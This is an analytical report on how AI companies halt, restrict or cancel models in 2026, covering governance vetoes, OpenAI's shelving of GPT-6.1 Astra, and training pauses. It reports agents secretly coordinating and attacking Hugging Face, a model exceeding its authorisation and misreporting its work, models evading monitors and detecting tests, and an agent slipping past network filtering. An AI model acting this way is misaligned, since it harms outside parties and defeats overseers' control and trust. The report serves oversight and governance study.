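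### Who can stop a Gemini release now

Until August 2026, the obvious person to halt a Google DeepMind system was Demis Hassabis, who ran the laboratory. On 5 August, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent, Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was handing over daily control. Hassabis became chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, and will advise on models and research. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, now runs it and reports to Pichai.

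The change had begun by June 2025, when Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to him, according to *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (Albergotti, 2025). Kavukcuoglu could therefore take some instructions from Google's chief executive while Hassabis still ran the laboratory, whereas now there is only one line of command.

Pichai and Hassabis did not say who can stop a release. Judging by the jobs they described, Kavukcuoglu can, because he oversees Gemini's development, and so can Pichai, because Kavukcuoglu reports to him. Alphabet's board could order Pichai to stop a release, and Page and Brin could replace that board if they voted together. Hassabis could warn any of them, but nothing Google has published gives him a veto as the laboratory's chair.

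Kavukcuoglu also runs the Gemini app, which has more than 950 million monthly users, and the teams that serve outside developers. If a test result suggests that a new model is dangerous, the person who has to act on it also runs an app that needs the model. OpenAI's chief executive has the same conflict, but a committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's directors can halt a release. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects and receives test results, and a separate council for extreme risks, but both consist of company employees. The laboratory's Institutional Review Committee, which helped decide how to release AlphaFold, also appeared to consist of employees, according to Schuett and colleagues.

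Several engineers told Nolan they worried the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying London remained central and DeepMind kept its research autonomy. Both could be right, because researchers may be free to choose what they study and still have no say over when Google releases the result.

The timing suggests commercial pressure. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and Google's best released model trailed those of several rivals. Pichai told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work". Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist, announced his departure on the same day, though a Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were not connected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Hassabis said the decision was his own and that he wanted time to influence how AI develops, and none of this shows that Google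 removed him for being too careful. But if the laboratory relied mainly on his informal influence to hold back a system, Google now needs a formal procedure for doing so.

The easiest safeguard would be to give Hassabis's new job a written power, for example to delay any Gemini release by 30 days. He knows the technology and no longer has to meet Gemini's deadlines. Alphabet's board could also require a vote of its independent directors to shorten the delay. Page and Brin would still have final control, but they would have to overrule a founder of the laboratory openly.

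### xAI and Meta

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. xAI lost less independence than DeepMind did when Google bought it, because Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI. xAI had started as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. No outside body was known to have power over its releases, so there was no known veto for SpaceX to remove.

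SpaceX's satellite internet business can help pay for xAI's computing while a model is on hold, if Musk chooses to use it that way. A stand-alone xAI would have had to borrow or sell shares to cover that expense. Musk can halt a Grok model with one instruction, but because he also runs SpaceX, a safety researcher at xAI who disagrees with him can't appeal to the parent company.

Meta's AI laboratories are parts of the company, so they have no directors of their own. In June 2025 Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang in charge, after Meta had paid about $14 billion for 49% of Wang's company, Scale AI. Within four months Meta had divided the new unit into four groups and cut about 600 jobs there. In 2023 it had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to product work. A safety team in such a company can lose its staff and responsibilities in an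 ordinary reorganisation, even if nobody decides to weaken safety.

Yet Meta has also shown that a company with a controlling founder can bind itself. Its Oversight Board can overrule it on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board whose decisions were binding. Meta pays a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. The board had a budget of $20 million a year. It has no power over the release of AI models, but Meta could set up a similar body that does, and this would cost very little compared with training a model.

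### The case for a rich parent

DeepMind might not have been safer as an independent company. A laboratory without a rich owner has to raise billions of dollars from investors, who can attach conditions, as OpenAI's did. Alphabet can pay for a delay from its advertising profits. It also has the chips, data centres and distribution that its rivals have to buy or rent, so a delay of a few months is less likely to ruin it.

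A large parent also has more to lose from an accident. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public. In December 2022 its executives told staff that the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because mistakes would do more harm to its reputation. That view gained some support in February 2023, when an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a telescope and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

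This is a good argument about what a parent can afford, but Google abandoned its caution when it faced competition. *Book review* quotes Mallaby's judgement that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Google had as much money and reputation to protect in March 2023 as in 2021, but by then a rival threatened its search business. The fall in its share price probably reflected fear of that threat as well as embarrassment over the error, so it may have pushed Google to hurry.

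A rich parent company makes a veto easier for a laboratory to honour, but the laboratory still needs someone with the power to issue one. The parent's ownership helps most when the danger would embarrass the parent and no rival is close, and least when a competitor has already released something similar, which is when the laboratory most needs that person.

### Terms that would survive a sale

Founders who want their safety veto to outlast a sale need to give it to someone the buyer can't dismiss. Schuett and colleagues compare internal ethics boards, whose members work for the company, with external ones, which are separate legal bodies. Management can disband an internal board at any time. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, though Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept one.

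The external board has to be a party to the contract. If only the founders and the buyer sign, the founders can later waive the terms, perhaps in return for better jobs or more stock. Even if the board signs, the parent company can break the contract and pay damages. A parent that expects to earn $10 billion from a model might pay $500 million to release it.

A special share would be stronger. The buyer could own every share in the laboratory except one, which would belong to a trust, much as Anthropic's trust holds its Class T share. That share could carry the right to block releases and to elect most of the laboratory's directors, and the laboratory's articles could require the trust's consent for any change to these rights. The laboratory would then no longer be wholly owned, so its directors would have a better basis for refusing the parent's orders. To stop the parent from getting around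 the share by moving the staff and models into another of its companies, as Google could when it took over the health team, the sale agreement would have to extend the veto to any company in the group that holds the weights.

Several smaller terms decide whether the board could use its veto in practice:

| Term | What the agreement should say | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The veto covers every frontier release and large-scale internal use | A board that has to wait for AGI before it can act |
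| Appointment | A formation committee picks the first members, who then choose their successors | The parent filling the board with its own executives |
| Removal | Only for misconduct, never because of a decision | Dismissal after an unwelcome veto |
| Money | The parent pays several years' funding into a trust in advance | A budget cut during a dispute |
| Information | Members can demand documents and question staff directly | Reliance on the parent's summaries |
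| Meetings | Members can call one themselves at short notice | A release before the next scheduled meeting |
| Publicity | The board publishes its members' names and the number of releases it has reviewed and blocked | A board that stops meeting without anyone noticing |

Schuett and colleagues discuss most of these choices for ethics boards in general, and they warn that apparent formalities such as the quorum can bias a board towards inaction. When a board has a veto, inaction can either allow a release or stop it, depending on the voting rule. Suppose the board has ten members and needs six votes to block a release. If only seven attend and five of them vote to block it, the release goes ahead. If the parent instead needs six votes to approve the release, the same split stops it. The agreement should require approval, so that an empty seat or a missed meeting delays the release.

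The agreement also needs a way for the parent to overrule the ethics board, since the board's members could be wrong or incompetent. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the company's directors override a decision if they reach the same majority as the ethics board did. At Alphabet or Meta, that majority would be too easy to get, because the founders can choose the directors. It would be better to require a vote of the parent's independent directors, a published reason and a 60-day wait, during which the ethics board could ask an outside laboratory to repeat the disputed tests.

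No buyer will like these terms, and some will offer less money or walk away. But the founders have the most bargaining power before they sign. DeepMind's leaders were still asking for independence seven years after the sale, when Google already owned everything they could have bargained with.

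## Withholding or restricting a finished model

By the time a company has full safety results for a new model, it has usually paid for the training and planned the launch. If the results are bad, it can cancel the model, delay it, release it only to selected users, or release it with some functions blocked.

The right choice depends mainly on where the danger comes from. If the company fears that criminals will misuse the model, it can vet its customers or block the dangerous functions. Neither helps much if the model lies about its work or ignores limits, because it can then harm an honest customer who makes an ordinary request.

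### What each choice costs and leaves behind

A company that cancels a finished model can often reuse much of what it paid for. A model starts as a base model, which is trained on huge amounts of data in a long first stage. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, shape how it behaves. The company can go back to the base model and repeat only the later stages. It loses sales in the meantime, and it has to either delete the cancelled weights or keep guarding them against theft.

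A delay also loses sales, and some customers who sign with a rival won't come back. But it gives the company time to repair the model or ask outsiders to test it. A delay is easier to overturn than a cancellation, because executives can propose a new launch date every week.

Releasing a model only to selected users can still do some good. If the model is good at finding security flaws, software makers can use it to fix their products before attackers get a similar model. But the company gives up most of the market, and it has to trust every selected organisation to protect its logins and monitor its own staff.

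Blocking some functions usually sacrifices the least revenue. The main risk is jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into doing what its developer trained it to refuse. Blocks that are too broad also annoy legitimate customers, who may have alternatives. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI priced that model the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1, so a customer tired of refusals could switch without paying a higher rate.

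Under all four choices, staff may keep using the unrestricted model with weaker safeguards than the public gets. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it believes that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which its agents carried out from an internal test. An order to withhold a model should therefore state separately whether staff may keep using it, for which tasks and with what monitoring. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

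### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, after The Wall Street Journal reported the decision earlier that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Its annual developer conference, where it often presents new products, was on 29 September.

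Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model could carry on with a task without asking permission and use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of its own actions than its predecessor did. These faults are worse together, because a user can repair the damage when an agent honestly reports overstepping its limits, but may not know of any damage if the report is false.

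The model may have overstepped partly because OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", its term for a model giving up before finishing a task. An agent trained to push through obstacles may also push through those that people set up to stop it. Jain said the right balance was hard to find.

According to news reports, Jain explained the decision. Reporters didn't identify who made it, but the chief executive normally has the final say. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly had faults in obedience and honesty, which the Preparedness Framework's capability thresholds don't cover, so no threshold seems to have required OpenAI to cancel the model. OpenAI deserves credit for cancelling it anyway, but without such a requirement, a different executive could have gone ahead despite the same results.

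OpenAI had other new models to sell when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It had released GPT-6 Astra 25 days earlier, and Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6 Sol and Luna had followed the week before the cancellation. On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, to that model's safety documentation. In October it gave a version of GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

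The cancelled version may also have been easy to replace. *GPT-6 Astra*, a September post on the forum LessWrong, claimed that 6.1 already existed and could be mostly trained within a week. If that is roughly right, OpenAI gave up much less than it would have by cancelling GPT-6 Astra itself.

It isn't clear that the substitute was safe on the same point. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said GPT-6 Astra was better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But when the UK's AI Security Institute tested both models in simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

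Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some runs GPT-6 Astra kept attacking after the testers told it that anything not on their list was out of bounds. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have realised that the scenario wasn't real. GPT-6 Astra could well be safer than its predecessor in office work and more dangerous in hacking tasks. A board that sees only one of these kinds of test would be misled, so it should ask which tests a model did worst on and who chose them.

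### How outsiders reacted, and what came next

Most of the researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

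*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not decide whether its own dangerous product goes on sale. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also wanted independent oversight. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the underlying fault, and that OpenAI would need evidence from beyond those tests.

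His warning applies to at least part of OpenAI's plan. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If the rewards depend on passing a test, the model may learn to recognise tests.

OpenAI soon released other models. It published safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation and two days before Anthropic's listing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the new Astra beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

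It is harder to tell whether OpenAI fixed the faults. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the two problems that led OpenAI to cancel 6.1. The fault may be much milder in 6.2, but outsiders can't tell without comparable scores for 6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring.

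OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the fault. But if a company cancels one model for misreporting its work and then sells another that is worse in this respect than the previous version, it should explain how much misreporting it will accept. A safety committee could require that explanation in writing before it clears a successor to any cancelled model.

### Restricted releases at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google

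In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model that could break into major operating systems and web browsers, from the public but gave selected partners access. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. NPR reports that Mythos was still restricted in November. After about two months, Anthropic could therefore sell most of the model's capabilities while keeping the most dangerous ones from the public.

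When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it limited both who could use the model and which functions they could use. On 1 September it concluded that the model was Critical in cybersecurity, the highest danger rating, and on 3 September it began the release. Selected organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the advanced hacking functions for a group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak programme. It released GPT-6 Astra despite the Critical rating, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results for obedience and honesty.

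This arrangement depends on monitoring to catch what the blocks miss, and GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to try. The company had not seen this lead to more violations in ordinary use.

The other two cases offer weaker evidence. In September, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially restricted access to it (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026). Restricting access can be a safety measure, but companies also do it when they are short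 of computing power or want a few large customers to find the bugs.

| Model | Reason | Who decided | Length | Substitute on sale? | Competitive position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Could find and exploit unknown security flaws | Anthropic; the founders and the trust agreed, according to Gadinis | About two months until Fable 5; Mythos still restricted in November | Yes, earlier Claude models and then Fable 5 | Believed it was ahead |
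| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions | Critical rating in cybersecurity | OpenAI | No end date announced at launch | Yes, the same model without those functions | Releasing models more slowly than rivals |
| Muse | Safety and security concerns | Meta, where Zuckerberg has the final say | Unclear | Yes, earlier Muse models | Behind OpenAI and Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeded its authorisation and misreported its work | OpenAI; reports do not name the person | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed after 50 days | Yes, GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | In a close race with Anthropic |
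| Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Google | Began on 30 September | Yes, earlier Gemini models | Trying to catch up |

### Is restraint only for companies that are ahead?

Some earlier decisions also fit Gadinis's point that Anthropic held back Mythos when it felt ahead. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger and larger versions over nine months, ending with the full model that November. OpenAI was ahead of most rivals and had no product that depended on the model.

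Anthropic had a version of its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and used it for safety research instead of selling it. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. This restraint was more expensive than any in the table, because Anthropic had no other model to sell and OpenAI won the early chatbot market.

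Companies have been more likely to hurry when a rival is close. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

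If a model is dangerous mainly because criminals could use it, withholding it protects people only while criminals can't get something similar elsewhere, so its developer has a respectable reason to hold back only when ahead of rivals. That reasoning doesn't apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, because an agent that exceeds its permissions harms the people who use it, whatever rivals are selling. Its developer should withhold it even if every rival is ahead.

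GPT-6.1 Astra is also the best evidence against Gadinis's point, since OpenAI cancelled it in a close race. Constellation Research had noted that month, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the company was already releasing models more slowly than its rivals. But OpenAI had just launched a substitute, and every other company in the table also had something else to sell. None of these cases shows that a company would withhold its only competitive model while it was losing customers.

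### Restraint as publicity

Since GPT-2, critics have said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a way to advertise it. The charge is fairly strong for Mythos, because a company that says its model can break into every major operating system is also telling customers and investors how good the model is, and Anthropic went public seven months later.

It is weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. But OpenAI still benefited from the cancellation. It was under scrutiny for its agents' break-ins, and on 18 November, the day after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, it cited the cancelled model as evidence that it was pacing its releases. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was unimpressed by such talk, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

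A halt that brings good publicity still keeps a dangerous model off the market, whatever the motive. The publicity can even help a board by giving executives a commercial reason to obey. But it favours halts that cost little and make a good story over those that are expensive and embarrassing. Outsiders also have trouble telling a dangerous model from a disappointing one that a company has cancelled and called dangerous.

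Companies could answer most of this by publishing a short safety report on every finished model they withhold. The report would list the tests the model failed, with its scores and the pass marks, and whether staff still use it. OpenAI already publishes such results for the models it sells. Doing the same for GPT-6.1 Astra would let outsiders check whether GPT-6.2 Astra was an improvement.

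## Pausing training and internal use

OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra to customers, but a model can also do harm from inside the company that built it. The most advanced models always exist there first. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep more and more of them internal, perhaps permanently, because a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more as a private advantage than as a product.

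These models may also run with weaker safeguards. OpenAI deliberately switched off the guardrails against hacking for the July test that ended in the attack on Hugging Face, as Transformer points out. Once a model moves into everyday use at OpenAI, employees can give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI's legal compliance only partly covers this danger. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet Californian and European rules, applies risk procedures to released models, but to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might evade human oversight.

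### The attack of July 2026

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an environment that should have been closed. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, were communicating through an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files during the period METR investigated, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

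*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also broke into four other services. OpenAI staff said at a security conference in August that the agents had worked together for months beforehand. The agents attacked another company without being told to, because it helped them achieve the goal OpenAI had set. OpenAI was slow to recognise what had happened, so its main halts began after the damage was done.

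### OpenAI's halts in order

Before the August pauses, OpenAI had suspended internal deployment of a model built to work alone on long tasks. According to IT Brief UK, the model took steps to get around an automated scanner and openly described them in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning.

| Halt | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
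| Long-task model, before August | Staff use of that model | Use of other models | OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring first | OpenAI restored access |
| Research computers, July | Frontier models running code or using tools that could reach the internet | Work without those abilities | Each job had to meet new security controls | Some jobs resumed; many involving Astra were still paused on 18 August |
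| Two-week pause, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Safer research environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI ended the pause after two weeks |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | That run | Smaller training runs and tests | Proof that safeguards worked, and more evidence that models behaved as intended | OpenAI started the run on 28 August |
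| Wider pause, announced by 25 September | All training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Apparently, customer products | The security gap closed, and further simulated attacks | OpenAI resumed on 1 October |

Besides blocking the trick the long-task model had used, OpenAI changed the model's monitoring and training. The monitoring used to judge each action separately. It now follows the direction of a whole session and can pause the session if the model seems to be working around a limit. OpenAI changed the training because it found that the model retained its instructions less reliably in long sessions.

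The July halt raised a practical problem, because a company that stops everything also stops the safety research it needs to end the halt. OpenAI therefore moved safety and alignment work to the newly secured environments first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

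The condition for the largest run was the vaguest. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment", but in August it didn't specify a score or test result that would be enough. It started the run ten days later, on the date given in *Path to Astra*. Without a stated threshold, outsiders could not have judged in advance whether that was too early.

### How the September pause began and ended

Less than a month later, on 20 September, another agent reached the internet from a training run. It had to identify the author of a blog post using an offline copy of the web, and its searches were failing. It found a gap in the network filtering that let it pass questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions,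 most containing clues from its task.

OpenAI called this "a lot less severe" than some earlier incidents, but it was the first since the company had tightened its security. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) concluded that those upgrades were insufficient. OpenAI stopped the run, then decided to pause the rest of its most advanced work. It said it would never resume training that model.

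Customers seem to have kept their products throughout, and OpenAI even added "dots" to GPT-6 Astra's safety documentation during the pause.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October. The company's count of 11 days for the pause includes the days when it had stopped only the affected run. It decided on the wider pause between 20 and 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted as little as six days.

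OpenAI says it met both of its conditions. It added two separate blocks, either of which would have stopped the September agent. It then had teams of agents running its strongest models attack the training environment, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's findings that these agents escaped their sandboxes (the closed environments they run in), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

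The word "trivially" doesn't rule out harder routes. If one exercise lasting days found several ways out, a longer one might well have found more. OpenAI had promised further attack tests but hadn't said what result would allow a restart, so almost any test followed by repairs would have met the condition.

### The pause procedure

OpenAI's August rules were supposed to make such decisions quick. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a real breach, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour.

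This monitoring covers reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. For Astra, it covers all tool use. It adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, although the percentage varies widely between jobs.

In September, an alert about an OpenAI training run came within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have shut down automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied, they took five times as long as it allowed. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". An automatic shutdown can make people slower to act, because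 they may assume that a run that is still going is allowed to continue.

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system to fix the mechanical part of halting a model. Every research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. When someone cancels the job, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code for their individual jobs. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses every request.

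The 35 seconds start only once a person or an automated monitor has decided to stop the job. In September, that decision was the slow part. OpenAI has since automated it for the clearest case, so work now stops if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But the September run was also supposed to stop automatically. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room and no figures on how often the company has used it.

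Alongside the safety reviews it announced on 18 November, OpenAI described different protections for research and for staff use. Research models train offline, inside several layers of isolation. For staff use, which needs wider access, OpenAI relies more on testing a model's behaviour beforehand and monitoring it closely afterwards.

Safety cases are meant to support the reviews. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, every research job in which a model worked as an agent needed an approved safety case. OpenAI had called safety cases an aspiration six weeks earlier, so this seems like rapid progress, but the company may now use the term for less rigorous documents.

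The September run shows how a safety case can fail. Its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but that didn't help much because detecting a breach is useful only if somebody then stops the run. A safety case should therefore also have to show that the procedure for stopping the run works, ideally with the results of a recent trial on a similar job.

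### Anthropic's narrower pause

Anthropic also halted some of its work that summer, after its own models broke into other organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. It also reportedly reassigned roughly 150 engineers, or about 3% of the staff it had in November.

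Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's two-week pause because Anthropic still let its models train in environments it considered less risky. A narrower pause is cheaper and may be enough if the company knows which environments are dangerous. OpenAI's September incident gives reason to doubt that a company would know, since it began with a task that amounted to looking someone up in an offline library.

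Moving engineers from product work to the problem is a good sign that a company wants to fix it, because skilled engineers are scarce and their old projects suffer. The board can also track these moves. If the engineers return to product work before the company has met its restart conditions, the directors should ask why.

### Who ordered the halts, and who could check them

No public evidence shows that a board ordered or reviewed any of these halts. In its August announcement, OpenAI said only that "we" slowed down, without naming a person or mentioning the Safety and Security Committee. It explained the September pause in the same way. Management normally decides under the OpenAI Preparedness Framework, though the committee may well have discussed the pauses in its confidential proceedings.

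It makes sense for staff or executives to order a pause, because it has to happen within minutes, while the restart can wait for a meeting. A board could require its safety committee to agree in writing before any paused frontier run resumes, which would give directors control of the decision most exposed to commercial pressure. This would have lengthened the September pause by perhaps a day or two.

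Outsiders couldn't verify the pauses while they were happening. TechSpot noted that OpenAI's announcement of the August slowdown gave no start date and no date for returning to its normal pace. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

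OpenAI has since brought in more evaluators, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to run tests, including whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use.

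The assessors' access falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

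Apollo's publication terms are better than that suggests. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

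Checking a pause could be much simpler than judging a model's intentions. Control Room determines whether each research job may generate output, so its records should show whether a paused job stayed paused. OpenAI could give METR those records and let it publish the pause dates.

### Would a company stop before an incident?

OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also cited evidence from its own assessments that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The dates don't fit that explanation very well. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause as already finished, so the pause must have begun by 4 August, but OpenAI did not decide that Astra might be Critical until 7 August. Earlier signs about Astra could have played a part, but the attack is the more likely cause.

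The dates also count against the suspicion that OpenAI paused because of politics. On 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened AI companies with Senate action, but the pause must have started before then. His threat could still have encouraged OpenAI to publicise the pause.

The restrictions on Astra are better evidence that OpenAI can act early. OpenAI held back many Astra jobs because of what the model might be able to do, and said that Astra had taken no part in the July attack. The September pause also came before any known harm to outsiders, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. But OpenAI made all of these decisions within about three months of the July attack, which had put it under intense scrutiny, so they are less reassuring than the same decisions would have been in June.

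California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes a much harsher view in a lawsuit filed in November. The state alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, and blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. If the count is right, only a few of those incidents led to a publicly known halt. Many may have been too minor to justify one, but a company that halts only after the worst incidents continues despite most of its warnings.

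Anthropic may have the best example of a halt that wasn't prompted by a safety incident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Pretraining produces the base model, so such a delay can push back everything built on it, whereas OpenAI's August pauses affected a later stage. So far, the only evidence for Anthropic's reason is its own statement. The company could support it by showing an outside evaluator the original dated decision and the evidence behind it.

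## Withdrawing a model that customers already use

Withdrawing a model that customers already use breaks things that worked the day before, whereas cancelling an unreleased model disappoints people who were waiting for it. A software company may have spent months connecting a model to its data and adjusting its instructions to suit how that model responds. If it has to switch overnight, its product may give worse answers or stop working, and its own customers will complain.

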